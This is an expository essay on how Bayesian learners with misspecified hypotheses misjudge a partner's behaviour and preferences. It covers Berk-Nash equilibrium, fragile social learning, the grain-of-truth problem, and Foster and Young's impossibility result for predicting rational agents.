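A zero can also do damage inside a hypothesis that is otherwise good. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give an abstract example that can be retold with favours. A learner has two ways of asking a colleague for help. Method A works 25% of the time and method B 75%. The learner considers only two theories:

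- A never works, and B works 75% of the time.
- Both work 25% of the time.

The first theory is exactly right about B and nearly right about A. But if A works even once, the learner has to reject that theory for good. From then on, the learner is certain that B works 25% of the time, even if it tries B 10,000 times and B works 7,500 times.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a Bayesian's beliefs when none of its hypotheses is true. Under certain conditions, the beliefs end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which are the ones closest to the truth in the following sense. If P(*y*) is the true probability of an observation *y*, and Q(*y*) is its probability under a hypothesis, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

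K = sum, over all possible observations *y*, of P(*y*) × ln(P(*y*)/Q(*y*))

A hypothesis's divergence from the truth is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which each observation favours the truth over the hypothesis. It is zero if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. On average, observations therefore favour the hypothesis with the smallest divergence over all the others considered.

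Suppose the learner still thinks that a fair-minded partner reciprocates 80% of the time and a selfish one 40%, but this partner reciprocates 60% of the time. The learner sees a result in every round because it watches the partner deal with other people.

| Hypothesis | Predicted rate of reciprocation | Divergence from the true rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-minded | 80% | 0.105 |
| Selfish | 40% | 0.081 |

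Both predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points, but the selfish hypothesis fits the data better. The fair-minded hypothesis gives exploitation a probability of only 20%, so it is penalized heavily when exploitation happens twice that often. After 1,000 rounds, a learner that started at even odds will typically put the odds that the partner is selfish at about 17 billion to one. It will then refuse to trust the partner, although trusting would earn it an average of 1.2 a round instead of 1.

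This learner could notice that something is wrong. It is sure that the partner reciprocates 40% of the time, so it should have seen 400 reciprocations, give or take 15 or so, but it has seen about 600. Bayesian updating only compares the hypotheses with one another, so the learner would have to check separately whether its favourite hypothesis fits the data.

Berk also showed that several hypotheses can be equally close to the truth, and that beliefs then need not converge. Suppose the learner thinks its partner cooperates either 10% or 90% of the time, while the partner actually decides by tossing a fair coin. Each act of cooperation multiplies the odds on the second hypothesis by nine, and each defection divides them by nine. After 10,000 rounds, one kind of move will typically outnumber the other by about 100, which makes the learner practically certain. But the more frequent move keeps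 changing, so the learner will repeatedly become certain of one hypothesis and then of the other.

### A partner that copies

Even when all of the learner's hypotheses are wrong, one can fit the partner's behavior well, so the learner gets no warning. Suppose that in each round the learner moves first, and the partner copies that move 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. The learner considers only a selfish partner, which cooperates 10% of the time, and a generous one, which cooperates 90% of the time, both regardless of what the learner does.

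If the learner always defects, it typically sees its partner defect nine times and cooperate once in ten rounds. Each defection multiplies the odds that the partner is selfish by nine, and the one cooperation divides them by nine. If the learner starts at even odds, it therefore ends at odds of 9⁸ (about 43 million) to one that its partner is selfish. If it always cooperates, it becomes just as sure that the same partner is generous.

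The first learner expects 10% cooperation and sees 10%, and the second expects 90% and sees 90%, so neither will find anything odd in its records, however carefully it checks them. The competitive players Kelley and Stahelski described may have misread their partners in this way.

Whether a belief lasts depends on what the learner chooses to do while holding it. Suppose that cooperating pays the learner 2 if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise, while defecting always pays 1. The learner expects cooperation to pay 0.2 on average if it believes the partner is selfish and 1.8 if it believes the partner is generous, so each belief leads it to repeat the behaviour that produced the belief. A learner that starts out 51% sure that the partner is generous cooperates in the first round, and nine times out of ten it ends up certain that the partner is generous and earns 1.8 a round. If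 it starts out only 49% sure, it defects, and nine times out of ten it ends up certain that the partner is selfish and earns 1 a round.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the pessimistic belief lasts. Suppose a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. A learner that thinks its moves don't influence the other player always expects to earn more by defecting, so it defects. It earns an average of 1.4 a round, but would have earned 2.7 by cooperating every time.

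Experimenting helped the pessimist in the trust game, but it doesn't help this learner much. If the learner has defected for ten rounds and then cooperates once, the partner will probably cooperate too. The learner treats this as one of the selfish partner's rare lapses, and its odds that the partner is selfish drop from 43 million to one to about 4.8 million to one. If it kept cooperating, it would eventually conclude that the partner is generous, but no sequence of moves can lead it to the partner's true preference, because that preference is not among the possibilities it considers.

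### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Berk's result takes the data as given, but the copying partner's behaviour depends on what the learner does. Esponda and Pouzo developed Berk-Nash equilibrium for such cases. A pattern of play is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if each player has a belief such that:

- the player's strategy is the best one according to that belief
- the belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, where the divergence counts each action in proportion to how often the player takes it

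The second condition makes the closest hypothesis depend on the player's own behaviour. If the learner facing the copying partner cooperates in a share *c* of rounds, the divergence is about 1.76*c* for the selfish hypothesis and 1.76(1 − *c*) for the generous one. So the selfish hypothesis is closer when the learner cooperates less than half the time, and the generous one is closer when it cooperates more.

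Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players' behaviour stabilises, it does so at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If every player's hypotheses include the truth, this is also a self-confirming equilibrium, so players can be wrong only about the consequences of actions that they don't take. If a player's hypotheses exclude the truth, that player can also be wrong about outcomes they observe repeatedly. The main theorem assumes that players care only about the current round and think their environment stays the same, so it doesn't cover players who try to influence one another's future behaviour.

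Behaviour doesn't always settle on a single action. In one example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Customers buy an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the seller earns 68 or 20. The seller knows that demand follows a straight line, *a* − *b* × price, but is sure that *a* is between 33 and 40 and *b* is between 3 and 3.5. The true values, *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, are outside those ranges.

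| What the seller charges | Line that fits best | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | Any line in the range that predicts sales of 2 at this price | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| 2 in 35 rounds out of 36, otherwise 10 | 40 − 3⅓ × price | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A seller that always charges 2 comes to think that 10 would be better, and one that always charges 10 comes to think that 2 would be. The only equilibrium is the mixture in the last row, where the seller thinks both prices are equally good. It tries the high price about once in 36 rounds and keeps doing worse than it expected, but no line in its range would explain these results better. The mistake costs it only about 1.3 a round. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, develop methods that also cover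 learners whose actions never settle.

In another example, a student performs twice, and each performance is better or worse than average only by chance. In between, an instructor praises or criticises the student, which has no effect on the second performance. If the instructor honestly criticises below-average performances and praises the rest, the second performance is on average 0.8 standard deviations better than the first after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise, because unusual results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. An instructor who has not considered this concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm. She then criticises some good performances too, and if she cares only about results and not about honesty, she ends up criticising every performance.

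A learner with a wrong theory can still act well. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers who face a progressive income tax and wrongly think that each extra euro is taxed at the same rate. One confuses this rate with the share of total income that goes in tax, which is lower than the rate on the last euro, and so works too much. The other estimates how tax changes with income around the usual level, and so learns the correct rate on the last euro and works the right amount. The theory would still give this worker the wrong rate after a large change in income.

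### Slight errors about other people's tastes

*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) shows that when people learn from one another, slightly wrong hypotheses can lead to badly wrong conclusions. When a learner instead receives a steady stream of direct evidence, slightly wrong hypotheses lead to only slightly wrong conclusions.

In the model, a large population wants to know some fact, such as the quality of a product. Each person gets one private hint at the start, then repeatedly chooses between two actions, such as recommending the product or not. In each round, everyone sees what one randomly chosen person does, but nobody sees how well their own choices turn out. People's choices depend on their tastes as well as on what they think of the product, so an observer has to allow for the range of tastes in the population. If everyone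 knows that range, they all learn the true quality.

Problems arise when everyone is slightly wrong about the range and assumes that others share their view of it. Frick and colleagues apply this to fake recommendations. In a simplified numerical version, a product's quality lies between 0 and 1. People recommend the product if they think its quality is above their personal standard, and these standards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone is honest and thinks the quality is 0.2, 20% of people recommend it. But 2% of the population are fakes who always recommend it, and nobody knows this.

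Suppose people start with the correct estimate of 0.2, and everyone can see what share of the population recommends the product. That share is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 21.6%, so people raise their estimate to 0.216, which raises the share to 23.2%. After 100 rounds, the estimate is about 0.89, and in the long run it approaches 1, whatever the true quality is.

People therefore never correct their errors about tastes, and misjudge the product instead. The private hints depended on the product's true quality, but they came only once. Everything people see afterwards depends on what others believe, so nothing corrects their estimates. Frick and colleagues point out that, except in boundary cases, the behaviour people see in the long run is exactly what they expect, so they have little reason to suspect a mistake.

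If people underestimate how varied tastes are, they can come to believe the product is of middling quality whether it is good or bad, and if they overestimate the variety, their beliefs tend towards one of the extremes. In general, when the error is small, people's conclusions can still depend on the true quality, but only a few conclusions are possible, and each covers a range of true qualities.

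These results depend on people having little direct evidence. If they kept testing the product themselves, a small enough error about tastes would lead to only a small error about quality, though weak tests would give little protection. A group who know the true range of tastes can also keep the others from being misled, provided the group knows exactly how many others are mistaken. If the group misjudges that number even slightly, some small errors about tastes will mislead everyone, including the group itself.

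The number of possible answers also matters. If the product's quality could only be 0.2 or 0.8, a share of 21.6% would be much closer to what people expect when quality is 0.2, so they would keep the right answer. If quality could be any whole number of hundredths, the estimate would climb from 0.2 to about 0.75, where the remaining gap would be too small to move it further. Frick and colleagues prove that the more possible answers there are, the smaller the error about tastes needed to cause this kind of failure.

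### How a learner can come to consider something new

A learner may read about copying strategies, or a friend may suggest that the learner's partner is only reacting to the learner's behavior. The learner then has to assign probability to a hypothesis it had not considered before. Karni and Vierø derive a rule for this from assumptions about how people choose between risky options. Under the rule, the learner reduces the probabilities of all the old hypotheses by the same proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism because it adds possibilities, whereas ordinary updating removes possibilities and redistributes their probability among the rest.

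For example, a learner might think that its partner is selfish with probability 60% and generous with probability 40%. It then thinks of a third possibility, that its partner is copying it, and gives this 25%. The other two fall to 45% and 30%, still in the ratio of three to two. The rule does not determine whether the new possibility should get 25% or 2%.

The learner's old records may help with that. Suppose the learner alternated between cooperating and defecting for 20 rounds, and the partner copied 18 of its 20 moves. The partner cooperated ten times, which fits the selfish and generous hypotheses equally badly. If the learner recorded both players' moves in each round, the full record is about 43 million times more probable under the copying hypothesis than under either of the others. A learner that kept only a count of the partner's moves couldn't use this evidence. If the learner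 had defected in all 20 rounds, even a complete record would not help it distinguish a selfish partner from a copying one, because both would have given the same replies with the same probabilities.

People may also expect to discover things that they cannot yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2014) model decision-makers whose choices take into account how likely they think such discoveries are. A learner like this could reserve some probability for the possibility that its partner wants something it has never thought of. But it could not update that probability in the usual way, because it cannot derive specific predictions from a preference it cannot describe.

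Interaction sometimes reveals possibilities that a player had not considered. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2021) distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which a player becomes aware of new ones. In his first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two things the agent might do, and would do well from either. She is unaware of a third, which is worth 10 to the agent and nothing to her. She delegates, the agent takes the third option, and from then on she does the job herself. Her first plan was reasonable given what she knew, but carrying it out showed her that the model of the game behind it was incomplete.

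Play can also settle before everyone has discovered everything. In Schipper's second example, the manager has an option of her own that the agent doesn't know about. If she delegated and the agent took a certain action, she could use this option to give both of them their best result. The agent can't see where that action would lead, so he has no reason to take it and chooses the selfish option as before. The manager stops delegating, and he never finds out what they both missed. She would gain by telling him, but she has no way to do so within the game. In other cases, a player who knows about an option doesn't want to reveal it.

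Schipper proves that for any such finite game, some process of sensible play and discovery leads to a stable point, where players discover nothing more and see nothing that contradicts their beliefs. His players are unaware of actions rather than preferences, and they think only about the current round. But a learner can miss a partner's unusual preference in the same way if it would show only in situations that neither has a reason to create.

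### Whether a larger preference space helps

The obvious solution is to start with a preference space so large that it almost certainly includes the true preference. Size alone slows learning only a little. A learner that spreads its initial belief evenly over a million hypotheses gives the true one a probability of one in a million. If every other hypothesis were as easy to rule out as the selfish partner in the first section, the true one would become as probable as all the others combined after only about 41 rounds.

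With infinitely many hypotheses, the learner must spread its initial belief more carefully. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that beliefs still concentrate near the closest hypotheses under suitable conditions. The speed depends on how complex the set of hypotheses is and how much initial probability lies near the closest ones. Esponda and Pouzo avoid such large sets, citing results by David Freedman and Persi Diaconis that updating in these settings can fail to reach the truth for most initial beliefs, even when the truth is among the possibilities.

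The larger problem is that the added hypotheses may fit the data equally well. Suppose the learner considers every fixed rule by which a partner could respond to the learner's last three moves. There are eight possible sequences of three moves, and a rule gives one of two replies to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A learner that always defects produces only one of the eight sequences. Seeing the partner's reply to it rules out half of the rules, but the other 128 remain however long the learner continues. With rules based on the last five moves, more than two billion would remain. The true rule is among them, but so are rules under which the partner would cooperate after a single cooperative move, and others under which no amount of cooperation would change its reply. Each rule may also fit several preferences, since different preferences can produce the same behavior.

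A larger space can still improve the learner's decisions, because it gives the learner a reason to test its beliefs. Suppose a learner that always defects thinks there is a 95% chance that its partner is selfish and a 5% chance that its partner is a copier. In the game where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1, cooperating once lowers the learner's expected payoff by 0.72 in that round. If the partner is a copier, switching permanently to cooperation would raise the learner's average payoff by 0.8 in every later round. Two cooperative replies in a row would raise the learner's probability that its partner is a copier from 5% to 81%, so a patient learner should try cooperating.

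## Predicting a player whose payoffs are unknown

The copying partner in the last section reacted to the learner's moves but followed the same rule in every round. A partner that is also learning may change its behaviour as its beliefs change. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) describes the resulting loop. What A has learned about B affects how A acts, and B may act differently after seeing A's actions. A's attempt to learn about B can therefore change B's behaviour. Premise 6 assumes that this does not happen.

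### Beliefs that contain a grain of truth

A learner can cope with a partner that adapts if it has considered how the partner adapts. The partner's strategy already specifies how it will respond to whatever the learner does.

Suppose the partner in the trust game reciprocates until the learner has trusted it ten times in a row, then exploits the learner in every fifth round. A learner that considers only fixed rates will conclude that the partner reciprocates 80% of the time, and will lose in every fifth round forever. Now suppose the learner initially gives this plan a probability of one in a thousand, and otherwise believes that the partner has an 80% chance of reciprocating in each round. Exploitation in rounds 15 and 20 fits the plan, and by round 25 the learner gives the plan a probability of about 77%, so it withholds trust in that round and avoids the loss.

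In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. They prove that if those beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others really use, each player eventually predicts the future course of play accurately. If the others randomise, this means predicting the probabilities of their actions correctly. Players who also know their own payoffs and maximise them end up playing approximately as in a Nash equilibrium.

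This result is the most encouraging in the theory for anyone who hopes that time will correct mistakes about others, but it concerns observed play, not the preferences behind it. A partner that exploits the learner every fifth round out of greed follows the same strategy as one that does so to test the learner's patience, so Kalai and Lehrer's players treat the two as one hypothesis. The players can also remain wrong about what would happen in situations that play never reaches.

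The grain of truth condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) trace the result to the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which requires two observers to agree on which events are possible. Their alternative proof clarifies the role of this requirement, and they conclude that it casts doubt on the result's relevance.

A learner cannot get around the difficulty by considering every possible strategy. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, uses a contrarian partner to show why. For any rule that forecasts the partner's next move, there is a contrarian who reciprocates whenever the rule's forecast chance of reciprocation is one half or less, and exploits otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. Every learner therefore has to leave some strategies out of consideration. Kalai and Lehrer's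 theorem helps only if the partner isn't using one of those strategies.

### Why best replies escape the beliefs behind them

Nachbar's main objection is that sensible partners tend to use exactly the strategies that learners leave out. Leaving out strategies would not be a problem if no sensible partner would use them.

Nachbar illustrates this with matching pennies. Ann and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins 1 from Ben if the pennies match, and Ben wins 1 from Ann if they don't. In his example, each thinks that the other is either tossing a coin every round, always playing heads, or always playing tails. Suppose both give these strategies probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

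Each then expects the other to play heads with probability 55%, so Ann plays heads to match and Ben plays tails to avoid matching. Ann has now seen tails, which rules out "always heads". She expects tails next with probability 72% and switches to tails. Ben has seen heads, expects more heads, and plays tails again, so Ann wins the second round.

By now Ben has seen one heads and one tails, so he is certain that Ann tosses a coin. Every choice earns him zero on average against a coin, so he may as well keep playing tails. Ann grows surer that he always plays tails, and keeps matching him. After a thousand rounds, Ben has watched Ann play tails 999 times in a row and still puts the chance of heads at 50%. He has updated correctly throughout, but neither player's list of possible strategies included the one the other was using. Ann's strategy is to play heads once and then respond to what Ben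 does.

Ben and Ann could each add the other's strategy to their own list, but their best replies to the longer lists would be more complicated and would tend to fall outside those lists too. Nachbar makes this argument in general form.

1. For any definite plan of Ann's, Ben has a plan that beats it in every round: work out what Ann will play, and play the opposite.
2. Ann could average zero by tossing a coin. So her plan can be a best reply to her beliefs only if she is convinced that Ben won't use the plan that beats it.
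3. Ben's plan is hardly more complicated than Ann's, since it only reverses the answer. If a list of plausible strategies is impartial between the players, and includes trivial variations on its members, it will include his plan whenever it includes hers.
4. Therefore no such list can both contain a best reply for each player and allow each to predict whatever the other picks from it.

Randomising does not help, because a random strategy is a best reply only if every definite plan it could produce is also a best reply. Nachbar states in the 1997 version that if the players' beliefs are diverse in this sense, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not choose.

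However patient the players are, the result holds for matching pennies and for battle of the sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. For many other games, Nachbar proves it only for impatient players. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) later extended it to a larger class of beliefs.

Nachbar claims only that cautious, open-minded beliefs cannot guarantee successful prediction. Ann and Ben would predict each other perfectly if each started certain that the other tosses a coin. But they would have to give "always heads" and "always tails" a probability of exactly zero, because giving even a small probability to one of them would make a definite choice better than a coin toss. They would then be in equilibrium before the first round and would learn nothing from playing.

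Norman (2022) is more optimistic in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. He argues that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that would be optimal, not every strategy on a list. He finds that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players gain by doing the same thing.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) instead constructs a set of strategies large enough to contain the best replies to beliefs about that same set. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and randomises where a definite answer would contradict itself. The paper calls this solution purely theoretical, though computers could in principle approximate it. Bayesian players who do not know what game they are in may still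 play badly, but the paper proves that players come close to a Nash equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that beliefs over strategies of this kind meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so Bayesian players who know the game they are repeating converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

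### Matching pennies with private prizes

Nachbar's argument depends on which beliefs count as open-minded. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) instead allows any beliefs and any way of learning from observed actions, and adds uncertainty about the players' payoffs.

In their example, the winner of each round gets a prize from the loser instead of a dollar.

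| | Ben plays heads | Ben plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays heads | Ben buys Ann an ice cream | Ann buys Ben a coke |
| Ann plays tails | Ann buys Ben some chips | Ben buys Ann a milk shake |

Ann's and Ben's tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize. When they play for dollars, both can work out that the only equilibrium is for each to toss a fair coin. When they play for prizes, Ann's equilibrium probabilities depend on Ben's tastes, and his depend on hers.

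Suppose first that each player cares only about the current round. Foster and Young imagine ten rounds in which Ben has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. Ann predicts that he will play tails next, so she decides to play tails. But if Ben is good at predicting Ann, he foresees this and plays heads, so her prediction is wrong. Any pair of predictions that leads both players to a definite choice fails in the same way, because one of them would then want to do the opposite of what the other expects. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

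A rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to it. To put numbers on this, suppose that buying a prize costs Ben 1, a coke is worth 1 to him, and chips are worth *v*, which could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. If he thinks that Ann will play heads with probability *p*, his expected payoffs are:

- Heads: (1 − *p*)*v* − *p*
- Tails: *p* − (1 − *p*)

These are equal only if *v* = 2*p*/(1 − *p*) − 1.

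| Ben's forecast that Ann plays heads | Value of chips at which he is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 49% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 51% | 1.08 |

Each forecast makes Ben indifferent between heads and tails at a single value of *v*. He plays heads for certain if chips are worth slightly more to him than that, and tails for certain if they are worth slightly less.

Ben's forecast of Ann also can't adjust to his tastes. Ann doesn't know *v*, so she can respond only to what she has seen, and his forecast can depend only on the moves so far and his initial beliefs. Ten rounds can go in 4¹⁰ different ways, or about a million, so there are at most that many values of *v* at which he could be indifferent in round 11. The range from 0.9 to 1.1 contains infinitely many values, so if *v* is drawn from a continuous distribution over that range, the probability that he is indifferent is zero. The same is true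 in every later round, and for Ann as well as Ben. In each round, at least one of them is therefore making a bad prediction.

James Jordan used this argument in 1993 to show that players who ignore the future cannot learn equilibria that require randomising. The argument depends on tastes varying continuously. If chips could be worth only 0.9, 1 or 1.1 to Ben, his forecast might well make him exactly indifferent between his choices.

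### What Foster and Young proved

Foster and Young's theorem covers players who look ahead, on the following assumptions:

- Two players repeat a game that starts from a zero-sum game with finitely many actions. In every Nash equilibrium of that game, both players use all their actions with positive probability.
- Before the first round, chance adds a small independent disturbance to every payoff. Each disturbance comes from a continuous distribution over a short interval, and stays the same in every round. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.
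- Each player is perfectly rational, so after every history its strategy maximises its expected payoff given its forecasts.
- The players may have any discount factors below one.
- They see all past actions, and may use any learning rule based on those actions alone.

If the disturbances are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

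The definition of learning to predict is fairly lenient. A player's error in a round is the difference between the probability it forecast for the other player's action and the true probability. The player learns to predict if its squared error, averaged over all rounds so far, goes to zero. It may still make bad forecasts, as long as they become rare enough. In the theorem they do not, and Foster and Young write that the forecast differs substantially from the true probability "a positive fraction of the time". This fraction could be small, but it does not shrink towards zero with more rounds.

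Each player knows that the other's payoffs are close to those of ordinary matching pennies. The slight uncertainty that remains is enough to prevent accurate prediction, because a player who expects even a little more from heads than from tails will choose heads rather than randomize.

Most relationships are less hostile than matching pennies. In the trust game, a fair-minded partner has no reason to be unpredictable, because both players gain when the learner correctly expects it to reciprocate. Foster and Young extend part of their result to every finite game, including those with more than two players, if the disturbances follow a bell curve. But for these games they show only that at least one player has a positive probability of never learning to predict. The disturbances could turn any game into something like matching pennies, but in a friendly game the probability of this may be tiny.

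### Why patience does not help

Patient players can sometimes follow predictable patterns without randomising, but Ann and Ben can't sustain a pattern of taking turns to win in ordinary matching pennies, even if each punishes the other for breaking it. At the start of a round that Ben is due to lose, the pattern is worth −1 + *d* − *d*² + … = −1/(1 + *d*) to him, where *d* is his discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is about −0.53. He could get zero by tossing a coin in every round, so he abandons the pattern.

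The proof of the theorem rules out all such patterns at once. If both players did learn to predict, then at some point they would be very likely to forecast each other accurately for a long stretch of rounds. Because the game is almost zero-sum and both forecasts are accurate, whatever one player expects to gain, the other expects to lose. Each can secure roughly zero by tossing a coin, so neither expects to lose much, and therefore neither can expect to gain much more than zero.

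This forces both players to randomise enough to leave real doubt about their next move in every round of the stretch. If Ben could see that Ann was 95% likely to play heads, he could play tails and win 0.9 on average in that round, then protect himself by tossing a coin in every later round, which would give him far more than zero.

A player that randomises throughout the stretch must be indifferent between playing heads in all of those rounds and playing tails in all of them. If the stretch is long enough, what happens afterwards hardly matters. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, everything after 44 rounds carries less than 1% of the total weight. Much as with Ben's chips, once the other payoffs are given, only one value of the remaining payoff makes the player indifferent, and a randomly drawn payoff almost never has that value. A higher discount factor requires a longer stretch,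 but the argument works for any discount factor below one.

### What the players can still learn

Players may fail to predict each other's individual moves even when behaviour is very regular on average. In a simple learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will choose heads and tails in the same proportions as in the past, and plays the best reply to that. In ordinary matching pennies, the proportions approach one half for both players. An observer who recorded only the totals would think that Ann and Ben were in equilibrium. Nachbar points out that each comes to believe that the other is tossing a coin, although typically neither is. In some games with more actions or more players, fictitious play produces cycles that an outside analyst can easily see but the players never notice.

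The theorem is also consistent with Ann learning what Ben wants. Suppose that Ben cares only about the current round, that chips are worth *v* = 1.05 to him, and that Ann can work out his forecasts but doesn't know *v*. When he forecasts heads at 50%, he plays heads, so she learns that *v* is above 1. When he forecasts 51%, he plays tails, so *v* is below 1.08. She now knows *v* quite precisely. But if his next forecast is 50.5%, he would be indifferent if *v* were 1.04, which is in the middle of the remaining range, so she still can't tell what he will do. Each choice narrows the range further, but the next one stays hard to predict as long as his forecasts keep dividing the range that remains.

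Foster and Young make a related point about players whose beliefs correctly reflect everything that past play has revealed about payoffs. These players' forecasts can be right on average over all the opponents they might face and still be far from correct for almost every particular opponent. Kalai and Lehrer's players, by contrast, predict the moves without having to learn the preferences. To find out whether Ben prefers chips to coke, Ann would do better to offer him a choice between the two outside the game, where he has no reason to outguess her. He might still hide his preference if he expected her to use it against him later.

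### Learners who are only approximately rational

The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality. When Ben values chips at 1.05 and forecasts heads at 50%, playing heads earns him 0.025 on average and playing tails earns zero. If he tossed a coin instead, he would earn only 0.0125 less per round on average and Ann could correctly forecast a 50% chance of heads, but a perfectly rational Ben always chooses the higher payoff.

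*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) describes players who learn by testing hypotheses about each other. In the simplest version, each player holds a hypothesis about how often the other chooses each action, and plays a strategy that is almost the best reply to it. From time to time, the player compares the hypothesis with the other's recent moves and adopts a new one if they don't match. Bad hypotheses keep failing this test, so the players keep replacing them. When both players happen to hold good hypotheses, the tests rarely fail, and the players keep those hypotheses for a long time.

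For any small number ε, the players can follow such a procedure and be in an approximate equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time, meaning that neither could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Players whose best replies depend on what the other does also learn to predict the other's behavior to within ε. This is consistent with the theorem because the players accept replies slightly worse than their best, and their forecasts only have to be approximately correct.

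The result concerns the very long run, and the search can take a long time. If one new pair of hypotheses in 10,000 were good enough and each test took 500 rounds, the players would need about five million rounds to find a good pair. They also learn nothing about each other's preferences, since their hypotheses are only about how often the other player chooses each action.

### Rules that ignore the other player's payoffs

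A player who doesn't know the other players' payoffs has to adjust its play by a rule that doesn't use them. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled. An uncoupled rule can still use the player's own payoffs and how everyone is playing.

Suppose that Ann and Ben play ordinary matching pennies, and each gradually shifts towards whichever side currently pays better, moving faster when the advantage is larger. Ann starts by playing heads 60% of the time and Ben 50%, so Ben moves towards tails. By the time he plays heads 40% of the time, Ann has dropped back to 50%. She continues down to 40% while he returns to 50%. He then rises to 60%, she follows, and they arrive back where they started. They circle the equilibrium forever without getting closer to it.

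Other uncoupled rules do better in this game, but Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled dynamics can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. In a given situation, an uncoupled player with given payoffs must adjust the same way whoever it is facing. An adjustment that brings play closer to equilibrium with one partner can therefore take it further away with another whose preferences are different. Unlike Foster and Young's theorem, this one does not assume that the players are rational or make forecasts.

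Random experimentation again offers a solution. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, describe players who use neither the other player's payoffs nor its actions, and may not even know they have an opponent. Each player occasionally tries something different, and picks a new strategy at random if the alternatives did clearly better than its usual play. In any finite two-person game, behaviour under these rules can come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

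Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that if a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players who can see each other's actions can reach one by remembering only the last two rounds. Suppose Ann and Ben want to have lunch together but can't communicate, and each goes to one of two cafés every day. A player returns to the same café if neither of them switched cafés between the last two days and their own choice was the best reply to the other's. Otherwise the player picks a café at random. On average, they settle on the same café after ten days, and they meet there every day from then on. Ann can then predict where Ben will be, but he may prefer the other café and come to this one only because she does.
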